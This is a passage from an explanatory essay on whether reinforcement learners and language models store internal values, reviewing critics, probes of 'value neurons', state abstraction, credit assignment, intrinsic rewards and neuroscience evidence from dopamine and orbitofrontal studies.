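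*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most systematic comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. Which method did better depended heavily on batch size, the number of attempts used for each update. On short maths problems, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with batches of 4 and 16, but GRPO tied or led with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. On long tasks in which an agent types commands into a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048.

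GRPO needed larger batches to catch up with PPO on longer tasks. In a simulated pendulum task lasting 5 steps, a batch of 4 was enough for GRPO to beat a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic, but when the task lasted 200 steps, GRPO needed a batch of 65,536. More attempts can therefore replace a critic, though this can take more computing time. In the terminal tasks, one version of PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 in about a quarter of the computing time. With the largest batch, however, GRPO matched PPO in 18 to 29 per cent less computing time. The terminal results are weaker evidence than the rest because they come from a single training run per setting.

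These results give a practical reason to estimate values during training when attempts take a lot of time or compute, but they don't show that a critic is necessary. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that rewards for the final outcome can be enough even for long tasks. It reports that GRPO is especially widely used to train agents, while PPO-family methods are still used for some large ones.

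The critic's values also belong to the training process more than to the trained model. Wei and colleagues gave their critics, but not the policy, information such as the solution to a maths problem or the hidden tests that graded a terminal task. Whether the trained model contains values of its own therefore depends on what its network has learned.

### Values implied by the probabilities

One argument finds values in the model's probabilities. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, whose subtitle calls a language model "secretly a Q-function", consider a model that earns rewards but pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model. They show that the policy that best balances the two, π*, satisfies

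β log(π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

The right-hand side is the undiscounted advantage of a token. The next state, s′, is the text with the token added. V* includes both future rewards and future penalties. The left-hand side contains only probabilities and the penalty weight, so for a model that is optimal in this sense, an observer can calculate the advantage of any token without a critic.

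Suppose an answer is a single token, either "7", which is correct and earns a reward of 1, or "8", which earns 0. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and β is 1. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by e to the power of the reward divided by β, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives "7" a probability of 0.73. The expected reward is 0.73 and the penalty is 0.11, so the value of the question is 0.62 and the advantage of "7" is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. The log of the probability ratio, log(0.73/0.5), is also 0.38. For "8", both calculations give −0.62.

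This method can't recover the value of the question itself. If the rewards were 11 and 10, the value would be 10.62, but the probabilities and advantages would be the same.

In the lever box, the gap between the two preferences kept growing with practice, whatever the food was worth. With the penalty, the gap stops growing when it reaches the difference in reward divided by β, which is 1 in this example. If "7" earned only 0.5, the gap would settle at 0.5. An optimal policy under this penalty therefore represents how much better one option is than another, as Sripada requires of a scale of value.

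However, the argument assumes that the model is optimal for the reward it was trained on. If training stops when "7" has a probability of only 0.6, the formula gives advantages of 0.18 and −0.22, a difference of 0.4 instead of 1. These advantages are correct for a reward that is only 0.4 higher for "7" than for "8", but training used a different reward.

Rafailov and colleagues note that every language model is optimal for some reward. This is true even of a network with random weights. The identity alone therefore gives only as-if values, because the observer has chosen a reward to fit the behaviour. It gives the advantages under the training reward only if training has made the model optimal for that reward.

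Real training is unlikely to get that close. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used a penalty weight of 0.001. In the single-token example, the best policy with this weight would favour "7" by odds of e¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, a number with more than 400 digits. The developers also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so comparing the finished model with the original doesn't give the ratio in the formula.

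In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) tested this kind of readout in practice. They had three models write four candidates for each paragraph of a solution, and used a score to choose which one to keep. When the score was the log ratio between a model after reinforcement learning and its base model, the models solved an average of 63.5 per cent of the problems in MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, compared with 66.1 per cent when the candidate was chosen at random. The log ratio therefore didn't help to find the better paragraph, although a difference of a few points may be partly noise.

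### Reading expected success from activations

A model could also represent values in its activations, the numbers that its layers calculate as it processes a text. Researchers look for these values with a probe, a small separate network trained to predict something from the activations. Xu and colleagues trained probes to predict, before a model had written any of its answer, whether the answer would be correct. The probability that the answer will be correct is the value of the question.

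Xu and colleagues then kept only the probe inputs with the largest weights. The predictions remained about as good with less than 1 per cent of the inputs. They call the remaining coordinates of the activations "value neurons", after cells in the brain that respond to the value of an option.

The predictions were better than chance but far from precise. Xu and colleagues measured how often a question the model would get right was scored higher than one it would get wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The predictions averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions. Asking the models how confident they were gave 0.52, but the length of the question alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model, length predicted better than the probe on both sets. Part of a probe's success may therefore come from superficial signs of difficulty. At the end of the answer, when much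 more evidence is available, the probes mostly scored above 0.8.

The researchers also looked for something like the temporal-difference error. They cut solutions into paragraphs and had the model finish each partial solution several times to estimate its chance of success at that point. If the chance rose from 0.3 to 0.8 after a paragraph, the error without discounting was +0.5. They trained a second set of probes to predict the larger changes from the activations, and these again used only a few neurons. The activity of one of these neurons peaked when a model found a crucial step and dipped when it made a logical mistake.

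When Xu and colleagues used these predictions to choose among four candidate paragraphs, the average score on MATH500 rose to 72.3 per cent, from 66.1 with random choice. The activations therefore contain useful information about progress. But the researchers read that information and chose the paragraph, so the result doesn't show that the model uses it when writing on its own.

### Whether the signals drive behaviour

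A probe can find information that the rest of the network does not use. For example, if a model's activations record the length of a question, a probe can use that length to predict failure, even if the model never uses it to estimate its chance of success. To show that an estimate of success is a stored value in the sense used here, researchers have to change the estimate and observe a suitable change in the model's behaviour.

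Xu and colleagues did this by setting the top 1 per cent of value neurons in one layer to zero. Averaged over four layers, a model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.2 to 20.3 per cent. Setting the same number of random neurons to zero left it at 74.6. They then compared reasoning with the recall of facts, using layer 2:

| Test | Ability | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
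| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

The model's reasoning clearly depends on these neurons, but perhaps not because they estimate success. They may also serve other functions that reasoning requires, in which case disabling them would impair it even if the estimates were irrelevant. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary. They note that some of the selected neurons may just have unusually large activations, and that probes trained on different answers may select different neurons. Layer 2 also showed the smallest drop in MATH500 accuracy. In layer 5, accuracy fell to 1.2 per cent, which looks more like a general breakdown than the loss of one estimate.

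A gentler method, called steering, adds a chosen pattern to the activations while the model writes. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applied it to models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. A probe could predict whether an answer would be correct before the model gave it. The paper then tested seven ways of choosing a pattern to add, including the probe's weights, the average difference between successful and unsuccessful answers, and a pattern trained with REINFORCE. The added patterns affected the output for about 32 tokens, but none consistently changed the success rate on new questions.

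The evaluations were small, and a failure to steer may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong pattern in the model's activations. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found, for a range of concepts, that probes often rely on patterns that have little effect on later layers. Restricting the probes to patterns with a large effect largely preserved their accuracy and made steering much more successful.

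The rate of success may also be the wrong thing to measure. Raising a student's estimate of their chances doesn't teach them algebra, but it might make them persist with a method instead of trying another. A better test for a language model would be to raise its estimate of success for one of two approaches and see whether it chose that approach more often.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing choices. They had Meta's Llama 3 70B play a game in which each round had two choices between left and right. The first led to one of two places but brought no reward, and the second brought a reward. The model played 100 games of 30 rounds, with random choices for the first seven. Its weights were frozen, so it could improve only through in-context learning. It often found the best strategy,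 while a smaller version with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance.

The researchers fitted several learning rules to the large model's choices. Q-learning fitted better than a rule based only on immediate rewards, with an error score of 2,729 against 2,864. A rule that repeated common choices scored 5,745, which was worse than chance.

The researchers looked for the quantities that Q-learning would use by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activations as a combination of features, few of which are active at once. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error of the fitted Q-learner, and so accounted for about a third of the variation in that error. When the researchers switched this feature off before each choice, the model earned less and its choices became less like a Q-learner's. Switching off the least correlated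 feature in the same layer did not make its choices less like a Q-learner's. Holding the error feature at a strongly negative value also weakened the traces of action values in later layers.

This is better evidence for stored values than a drop in maths scores, because the intervention changed the pattern of choices and the control did not. But it does not show that the model prefers an option because its internal estimate of that option's value is high, since the intervention disrupted an error signal instead of raising the value of one option.

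Their second experiment shows why a value inside a model need not be the model's own. Llama read the moves of Q-learning agents in a five-by-five grid and predicted what they would do next. It predicted the same moves better when the record contained the correct rewards rather than random ones. Some of Llama's features had correlations of at least 0.75 with the agents' temporal-difference errors, and switching off four of them made the predictions worse. But the rewards belonged to the agents, so Llama could track how well they were doing without caring about the outcome, as a chess commentator can with the players.

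A third task had no rewards. Llama had to predict the next item in a sequence generated by a random walk through a network of items. Demircan and colleagues again found signals that resembled temporal-difference errors, this time for predictions of which items would come up later. The same kind of calculation can therefore be used for prediction in general.

Demircan and colleagues stress that the model had learned only to predict the next token, so such signals can appear without training on rewards. Xu and colleagues found that two models trained separately by reinforcement learning from the same base model had value neurons in many of the same positions, more than chance would explain, so the neurons may have acquired their role before either model received a reward. Probing the base model as well, and repeating the interventions before and after reinforcement learning, would help to show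 how much of the signal comes from the rewards.

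## Whether every sensation and every action needs its own value

When researchers find estimates of success inside a language model, the estimates are for the whole text so far, not for each word. The claim that a capable agent values everything it senses and does requires much more, though how much more depends on what it means for an agent's values to cover everything.

### Three kinds of coverage

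An agent might be able to return a value for any input, have a distinct value for each input, or have an accurate value for each input.

Any neural network that estimates values can output one for any input. A network trained on pictures of the lever box still outputs a number when shown a cathedral or a screen of random dots, because its layers multiply and add whatever numbers they receive. That number may have nothing to do with future reward. In this sense the claim is true of every such network, trained or untrained, and not just of capable agents.

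An agent can value sensations accurately without giving each one a different value. If ten different sounds all mean that food is one press away, the accurate value is the same for all ten. A network with random weights gives almost every picture a different value, but nearly all of these values are wrong.

In a large environment, no agent can have accurate values for everything, because it meets only some situations and has to estimate the rest from their resemblance to those. It doesn't need them either, since accuracy matters most where an error would change the agent's choice. Under the light, for example, the correct values of pressing and waiting are 1 and 0.9, so an agent whose estimates are both wrong by 0.04 still presses.

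### Ignoring the wallpaper

Suppose the lever box has red wallpaper in some trials and green wallpaper in others. The colour affects nothing, but the agent can see it, so there are now four observations instead of two:

| | Red wallpaper | Green wallpaper |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Light | 1 | 1 |

If a box can be red or green and the colour is irrelevant, an agent that stores a separate value for each observation has to learn everything twice, because what it learns in a red box doesn't help it in a green one. If the box had 20 such details, each with two versions, the agent would have to learn about two million values instead of two. A good learner should therefore ignore the colour.

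State abstraction means treating several states as one. The standard rule for doing so without loss is bisimulation. As *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) defines it, an agent may merge two states only if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each merged group.

To apply the rule to the lever box, we first group states with the same rewards. Pressing under the light earns 1 whatever the wallpaper colour, so the two light states form one group. The two tone states form another, because no action there earns anything. We then check where the actions lead. For both colours, pressing at the tone leads to the light group and waiting leads back to the tone group, so neither group has to split. The agent is left with two groups and doesn't need to track the colour. If the lever worked only with green wallpaper, the groups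 would split and the agent would have to track it.

An agent needs even fewer distinctions to act well than to estimate values accurately. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* lists five types of abstraction from earlier work, the loosest of which preserves only the best action in each state. In the lever box, the best action is always to press, so this rule merges the tone and the light as well, and the agent can act perfectly without telling any of its sensations apart. But if the agent estimates a value for the single merged state, it gets about 0.91, while the true values are 0.9 for the tone and 1 for the light.

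### What a model may leave out

An agent that plans ahead needs a model of its environment, and the model raises the same question of what to ignore. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose that a model should be correct only about what the agent will use it for. They call two models value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if both models give the same result for

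E[r + γv(s′)]

in every state, for every policy and every function v in those sets. This is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, except that v can be any function that assigns a number to each state.

Suppose a model correctly predicts that pressing at the tone turns on the light, but wrongly predicts that the wallpaper will change colour. If v is the agent's value function, the mistake doesn't change the result, which is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for either colour. The mistake would change the result if v were instead 1 for green wallpaper and 0 for red.

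Each additional function rules out some models. The version of the box where the tone starts again after the food has four states and two actions, so a full description of its transitions contains 24 free numbers. If the model must be correct for both "always press" and "always wait", a bound proved by Grimm and colleagues leaves at most 16 of those numbers free with two independent functions, at most 8 with three, and none with four. A model that is correct for every policy and every function must reproduce the environment perfectly, in every detail.

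Grimm and colleagues tested the principle on small tasks such as walking through four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. They limited the models' complexity and compared value-equivalent models with models that learned to predict the next state as well as possible. The value-equivalent models led to better behaviour, especially under the tightest limits. An agent with limited capacity can therefore do better by leaving out of its model what doesn't affect its values.

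In a later paper, *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) relax this requirement, so that the model only has to give each policy its correct value function. They prove that if it does this for every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state), then the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment. They also prove that a model can leave out a feature or describe it incorrectly without harming the agent's plans if the feature, such as the background of an image, never affects the values of the policies under consideration.

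However, an agent's own behaviour can make an irrelevant feature relevant. Suppose the wallpaper changes colour at random at every step, and the agent presses only when it is red. The value of the light is then 1 when the wallpaper is red and about 0.82 when it is green, because the agent waits on green. A model that must be correct for every deterministic policy, including this one, therefore has to represent the colours correctly. But the agent loses nothing by considering only policies that ignore the colour, since the best policy is one of them.

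### Experiments with distracting backgrounds

*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent test of how well learners ignore irrelevant detail. The team trained simulated robots on 34 tasks with added distractions, covering 370 combinations of task and distraction. Some robots received measurements such as joint angles, mixed with random numbers. Others received images with photographs, videos or random dots in the background.

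Five of the seven methods learned a measure of distance between observations, based on bisimulation or a related idea. Two observations are close if they lead to similar rewards and similar futures, so two pictures of the same robot in front of different backgrounds should be close. The other two, soft actor-critic and DeepMDP, had no such measure. Soft actor-critic learned to process its observations only by training its policy and critic, while DeepMDP also learned to predict its next reward and its own next internal representation.

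The researchers measured how well each agent ignored distractions with a score called the denoising factor:

(N − P) / (N + P)

P is the average distance between the agent's representations of the same situation with different distractions, and N is the average distance between its representations of two randomly chosen observations. If P is 1 and N is 9, the factor is 0.8. The factor would be 1 for an agent that ignored distractions completely.

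Greyscale video backgrounds, which earlier studies had often used as a test, were hardly more difficult than a plain background. Random dots that changed at every step were the most difficult background. Soft actor-critic and DeepMDP did well compared with most of the specialised methods. A standard step that rescales the representation helped more than many of the specialised techniques. In one noisy task, where a simulated finger turns an object, it raised DeepMDP's average score from 168 to 926 out of 1,000.

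Luo and colleagues trained a separate network with the distance measure alone to find out what it contributed, using data collected by a soft actor-critic agent. The network learned to ignore some of the distractions, but less well than one trained to predict its own next representation. Combining the two objectives generally did not improve the results further. So an agent can learn to ignore much of what it senses without an explicit rule for what is irrelevant, though the results with random dots show that this is not automatic.

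All the methods performed poorly when the still photographs in the background differed from those used in training. Luo and colleagues suggest that still images vary too little for an agent to learn what it can ignore. For example, an agent that has seen only red wallpaper has no evidence that the colour is irrelevant.

### Preparing for new goals

The best argument for wide coverage is that irrelevant details can become relevant. Suppose the engineer changes the lever so that it works only with green wallpaper. An agent that has learned to ignore the colour now sees the lever fail in some trials for no apparent reason, and it has to learn to notice the colour before it can learn how it affects the lever. An agent that had kept track of the colour could skip the first step.

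One way to keep track of many things is to learn general value functions. An ordinary value function predicts the sum of future rewards, while a general one can predict the sum of any signal. White, Modayil and Sutton (2012), in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, describe general value functions as a way to represent facts about the world that a long-lived agent might find useful. Each asks a question about what would happen under a particular policy. If the agent in the lever box always presses, three such questions have these answers:

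| Question | Answer at the tone | Answer under the light |
|---|---|---|
| What is the discounted amount of food to come? | 0.9 | 1 |
| How many more times will the light come on in this trial? | 1 | 0 |
| How many more presses until the trial ends? | 2 | 1 |

Only the first answer is a value in the usual sense, but the agent can learn all three with temporal-difference errors by putting the relevant signal in place of the reward.

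*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues) presents a learning system for robots built on this idea, with many independent learners, called demons, that each answer one question. In related work, *Acquiring a Broad Range of Empirical Knowledge in Real Time* (Modayil, White and colleagues, 2012) describes a mobile robot that learned thousands of accurate predictions and updated them ten times a second. The predictions covered all of the robot's sensors, over several lengths of time. None of these systems comes closer to having a number for everything the agent senses.

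But predicting a sensation is different from valuing it. A robot can predict that a bright light will appear in three seconds without seeking or avoiding it. In *Horde*, each demon has its own policy and reward, which are unrelated to those of the robot's main task. Some demons learn to achieve a goal, such as reaching the brightest place in the room. A robot can have one demon that learns to find light and another that learns to find darkness, even if the robot prefers neither.

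Wide coverage can also help an agent pursue new goals. In *World Value Functions*, Nangue Tasse, Rosman and James (2022) trained an agent in a grid of four rooms, where each move gave a reward of −0.1 and stopping in the right place gave 10. The agent learned the value of reaching every square, not just the one the current task rewarded, because the researchers had it choose a goal for itself and added a large penalty for stopping anywhere else.

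When the task changed, the agent only needed to know the new rewards. Suppose square A is six moves away and has a reward of 10, square B is three moves away and has a reward of 5, and each move subtracts 0.1. Going to A then yields 9.4 and going to B yields 4.7. If the rewards are swapped, A yields 4.4 and B yields 9.7. The agent already knows both routes, so it can change its destination at once. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that this works when the outcome of each action is certain and tasks differ only in their rewards for stopping.

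In a grid of 100 squares with five actions, an ordinary table contains 500 action values, and one that treats every square as a goal contains 50,000. Surprisingly, the agent learned this larger set from less experience than an ordinary learner needed. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suspect that pursuing so many goals made it explore better. But if each square could also have wallpaper in either of two colours, the number of states and the number of goals would both double, and the table would have 200,000 entries. An agent preparing for many goals therefore still has good reason to ignore most details.

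The number of possible questions is also unlimited, since each combination of policy, signal and length of time gives a new one. Even an agent with thousands of demons has to leave most of them out. Which questions it should keep depends on the goals it is likely to have.

### Credit for individual actions

A robot's motor may accept any voltage between 0 and 12, which gives infinitely many actions, so a learner cannot store a separate value for each one. A network can calculate a value for any of them, but the learner will have tried only a few. The harder problem is credit assignment, which means working out which of the actions it took were responsible for a later reward.

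The usual method gives more credit to recent actions. Suppose a press brings food 50 steps later, and the agent happens to scratch the wall just before the food arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, the scratch gets a weight of 1 and the press gets about 0.005. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (Schubert, 2022) gives two more examples where crediting actions by their timing is misleading. If a task requires a series of correct actions, each deserves the same credit, but the early ones get less. If one mistake at the end ruins the result, the correct actions before it also get some of the blame.

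GRPO avoids favouring recent actions, but only by giving every token in an answer the same credit. An alternative is hindsight credit assignment, in which the agent estimates how likely each action was, given the outcome that followed, and divides that by the action's usual probability.

Suppose an agent presses in half its trials and scratches the wall in half of them, independently, and gets food only if it presses. In the trials with food, the probability of a press is 1, twice the usual 0.5, so pressing gets a weight of 2 and not pressing gets a weight of 0. The probability of a scratch is still 0.5, so scratching and not scratching both get a weight of 1. The agent learns to press and learns nothing about scratching, whatever the delay. It can also assign credit to actions it didn't take.

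These probabilities change whenever the policy does, and in Schubert's experiments the estimates lagged behind. Schubert then added irrelevant features to the environments and gave the agent the causal relationships it needed to ignore them. This version outperformed the original method in every environment and the timing-based method on several tasks. Ignoring irrelevant sensations therefore makes it easier to assign credit to actions.

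### Credit without a model

To know that an action caused a reward, an agent seems to need a model of what would have happened otherwise. Abram Demski asks whether this is always so in *The Credit Assignment Problem*. He revisits a debate about classifier systems, which are programs made of many condition-action rules. One school evaluated whole sets of rules at once, as evolutionary search does with agents. Another tried to give credit to each rule, using a method that Demski considers a very poor approximation.

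REINFORCE looks like a counterexample because it learns without a model. But it arguably relies on a simple assumption about cause and effect, that every action in a trial may have contributed to every later reward in that trial and nothing outside the trial matters. If experience isn't divided into trials, an agent that waits for the end before updating never learns.

However, REINFORCE can use eligibility traces, the fading marks left by each action, to update the agent's policy as soon as each reward arrives. These updates will often attribute a reward to the wrong action, but such errors can cancel out.

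Suppose the agent gets an unavoidable shock of −1 at noon, and just before noon it presses with probability 0.8 and otherwise waits. With a step size of 0.1, the shock lowers the preference for pressing by 0.02 if the agent pressed and raises it by 0.08 if it waited. The average change is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0, so over many days the agent learns nothing false about pressing. Demski came to accept this kind of learner as a plausible counterexample to the view that credit assignment requires a model.

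A model can still save a lot of time. Without one, the agent needs enough experience for the errors to cancel out, and it can't learn from effects that arrive after the marks have faded. A mark that shrinks by a tenth at each step has about 0.003 per cent of its original strength after 100 steps.

### Routines as single choices

An agent can also reduce the number of actions that need values by choosing whole routines. In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh described such routines as options. An option has a condition for starting, a policy to follow while it lasts, and a condition for stopping. If it takes k steps and ends in state s′, its value is

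Q(s, option) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)]

In the box with 20 lights, food arrives only after the twentieth press. An agent that chooses every press separately might store 40 action values, one for pressing and one for waiting at each light. An agent with the option "press until the food comes" needs only two values at the start, 0.9¹⁹ (about 0.14) for beginning now and about 0.12 for waiting one step first. The food is also one choice away instead of 20, which makes credit assignment much easier.

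If the agent learned the routine from reward, it had to assign credit to the individual presses at some point, whether or not it stored their values. Alternatively, a designer or evolution could have supplied the routine ready-made. Once the agent has the routine, it needs a value for each press only if something goes wrong. If the lever jams at the seventh light, an agent that evaluates only whole routines will keep pressing, whereas one that can reconsider partway through may stop.

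### Rewards for novelty

Similarly, a designer has to decide which sensations should earn a reward. Food is an obvious choice, but animals also work for things that don't satisfy any bodily need. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, report that hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and that monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. They conclude that evolution built in these motives, since young animals explore before they could have learned that exploring leads to food.

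Singh and colleagues searched for the rewards that would be most useful to an artificial agent. The agent lived in a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two corners. A closed box always contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. An open box closed with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The researchers judged each agent by how much it ate in its lifetime, but let it learn from a different reward.

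They tried 54,000 reward functions, which depended on whether the agent was hungry and whether the boxes were open, half-open or closed. In one version of the experiment, food was available only in the last 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function gave a high reward for having just eaten, but it also made opening a box more rewarding than being hungry with no box half-open. The agent therefore played with the boxes during the first half of its life, and already knew how to reach them when the food appeared.

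This agent ate more than any agent whose reward depended only on eating. It ran back and forth between the boxes, while the best of those agents mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close. Some reward functions rewarded playing too strongly, which led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time and miss meals.

The best reward function used very little of what the agent sensed. It distinguished only seven combinations of hunger and box positions, and ignored where the agent was. The boxes were in different places in different lives, so the agent learned the values of locations for itself. But the researchers had chosen in advance which features the rewards could depend on, so the experiment doesn't show that a search over all possible sensations would have ended up with so few.

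A more general approach is to reward the agent for anything new, by adding a bonus that grows with its error in predicting its latest observation. The first time the light comes on, the agent has not predicted it and receives a large bonus. After a few trials it can predict the light, and the bonus disappears. The agent therefore has a reason to seek out every unfamiliar sensation, whether or not it is connected with food.

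This can fail if the environment contains random noise. Suppose the lever box has a screen that shows static whenever the agent waits. The agent can never predict the next pattern of dots, so the bonus never disappears. If the bonus averages 0.3 per step, watching the screen forever is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. Pressing under the light brings food worth 1 and ends the trial, so the agent watches the screen and never eats. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

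One remedy is to reward the agent when its predictions improve, instead of when they are wrong. Its predictions of the static don't improve, so it earns no bonus by watching. But improvement is harder to measure than error, because the agent has to compare its predictions over time. Another remedy is to give the bonus only for things the agent can affect. The bonus then no longer draws the agent to noise it can't influence, but it also no longer makes the agent curious about the weather, which an animal can't change but may need to predict.

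## What experiments on animals and people show about internal values

Animals and people are the most flexible learners that nobody designed, so they are the main natural evidence for testing the claim. Experiments on them can show whether evolution relied on values, and a behaviour that animals learn without values would be a counterexample for behaviour of that kind. Neuroscientists have to infer from recordings and behaviour whether a rat or a person has a critic, whereas engineers know whether a learner they train has one because they decided whether to include it.

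### Dopamine and the temporal-difference error

Small groups of neurons deep in the brain release the chemical dopamine over large areas of the brain. Wolfram Schultz recorded from these neurons in monkeys that were learning to expect fruit juice after a signal such as a light. At first, the neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. Once a monkey had learned that the signal predicted juice, they fired at the signal and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, they briefly stopped firing at the moment it was due.

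In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that a temporal-difference error follows the same pattern. Suppose the agent in the lever box always presses, and the tone sounds at an unpredictable moment after a long wait, when the expected return is close to 0. The errors before and after training are:

| Event | Error before training | Error after training |
|---|---|---|
| The tone sounds | 0 | +0.81 |
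| The light comes on | 0 | 0 |
| The food arrives | +1 | 0 |
| The food fails to arrive | 0 | −1 |

After training, V(tone) is 0.9, so the error at the tone is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81. The error at the food is 0 because the predicted return is already 1. If the food doesn't come, the error is 0 − 1 = −1, which corresponds to the neurons falling silent.

An agent needs estimates of V to calculate these errors, so if dopamine neurons signal the temporal-difference error, the brain stores values of states. The silence is especially good evidence because nothing happened at that moment except that a prediction failed.

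These would be a critic's values, though, and Hayden and Niv point out that a critic doesn't store the values of individual actions. Dopamine activity has more than one possible meaning because it also varies with an animal's movements and with new or striking events, as Coddington, Lindo and Dudman point out in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*.

### Value signals in the cortex

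Other researchers have looked for values in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. In a 2006 experiment, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad let monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey chooses one drop of the first juice about as often as three drops of the second, we can infer that a drop of the first is worth three times as much to the monkey. The activity of some neurons varied with the value of the chosen juice, whichever juice it was, as we would expect if the monkey compared the juices on a common scale.

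Brain imaging extends this to people and to many more goods. Sripada reviews studies showing that activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex increases with the expected value of what a person is offered. These goods include food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes. The activity also predicts which of them the person will choose, or how much of one they will trade for another.

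Hayden and Niv object that neural activity can vary with value without encoding it. A thirsty monkey pays more attention to a large drop of juice than to a small one, and reaches for it with more vigour. A neuron that controlled the vigour of the reach would therefore look like a value neuron. Experimenters try to control for such factors, but they can't control for all of them. For example, an animal can shift its attention without moving its eyes.

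Neurons that only identify an option can appear to encode its value. Suppose each neuron in a monkey responds with a different strength to each of three juices, for reasons unrelated to their value. There are six possible orders of response. One matches the monkey's preferences and another reverses them, so by chance the responses of about a third of the neurons would seem to rise or fall steadily with value. Hayden and Niv report that some orbitofrontal neurons fire more for better options and others fire less, while most show no relation to value.

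Hayden and Niv also reinterpret an early finding by Léon Tremblay and Schultz. Orbitofrontal neurons in monkeys responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better, but strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. If the neurons supplied values for the monkey to compare, their response to an option shouldn't depend on the alternative. Hayden and Niv think such neurons more likely represent the result of a comparison. They say most later studies support a code that depends on the alternatives, though some found more stable responses.

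A better test would check whether values add up, as they should on a common scale. If an animal sees two pictures that each promise 0.1 millilitres of juice, the response to the pair should resemble the response to a single picture that promises 0.2 millilitres. The pair would have to be new to the animal, so that it couldn't have learned to recognise the combination. In 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had done this experiment. They also propose changing an animal's preference without changing what the options are worth, for example by showing it one option more often. A neuron that encodes worth should respond as before, but so far activity in supposed value regions has tended to change along with preferences.

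The imaging results answer the objection about identity well, since a code for the identity of foods wouldn't predict how people trade food for money. They answer the objection about attention less well, because people usually attend to things they want, whether food, money or a face.

### Values relative to the alternatives

Hayden and Niv support their case with an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues in which people learned about options in pairs. For example, A might win £1 three times in four and B once in four, while C loses £1 once in four and D three times in four. People learn to prefer A to B and C to D. The experimenter then asks them to choose between B and C, which they have not seen together before.

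| Option | Expected winnings | Difference from the average of its pair |
|---|---|---|
| A | +£0.75 | +£0.25 |
| B | +£0.25 | −£0.25 |
| C | −£0.25 | +£0.25 |
| D | −£0.75 | −£0.25 |

B is worth 50p more than C on average, but people in the experiment tended to choose the equivalent of C. Hayden and Niv conclude that people had learned a policy of taking C in its pair and avoiding B in its pair, and that they carried these tendencies over to the new choice.

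The last column gives each option's advantage for someone who picks at random within each pair. A learner that stored these advantages would make the same mistake. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people didn't store a fixed value for each option on one common scale, but it doesn't show that they stored no evaluations.

The same goes for a study by Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw, who showed people the outcomes of both the option they chose and the one they rejected. Behaviour and brain signals suggested that people changed their assessments of the two options in opposite directions. If the chosen option wins, the rejected one becomes less attractive, even though it is worth as much as before. A policy changes this way because its probabilities must add up to 1, but any measure of how much better one option is than the other would also change this way.

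### Rats that stop pressing the lever

Behaviour alone provides some of the clearest evidence that animals use values when they act. In 1982, Christopher Adams reported experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for sugar. He then made the sugar unattractive by pairing it with illness, away from the lever. When the rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less, even though pressing brought no sugar during the test and had never made them ill.

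A learner that changes its tendency to press only after pressing and seeing the result couldn't do this. The rats must have combined the knowledge that pressing brings sugar with the knowledge that sugar is now bad. The sugar's new value therefore affected the choice itself.

However, rats that had practised for much longer kept pressing after the sugar had lost its appeal. So with practice, an action can stop depending on the current value of its outcome. Psychologists call the practised behaviour a habit, but disagree about what produces it.

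One explanation, which the editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* attributes to computational reinforcement learning, is that a habit relies on an old value. The rat has learned a value for pressing from past rewards and doesn't recalculate it using what it now knows about the sugar. The value stays high until the rat presses and gets the bad sugar. On this account, the rat's persistence is evidence for stored values.

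### Habits as repetition

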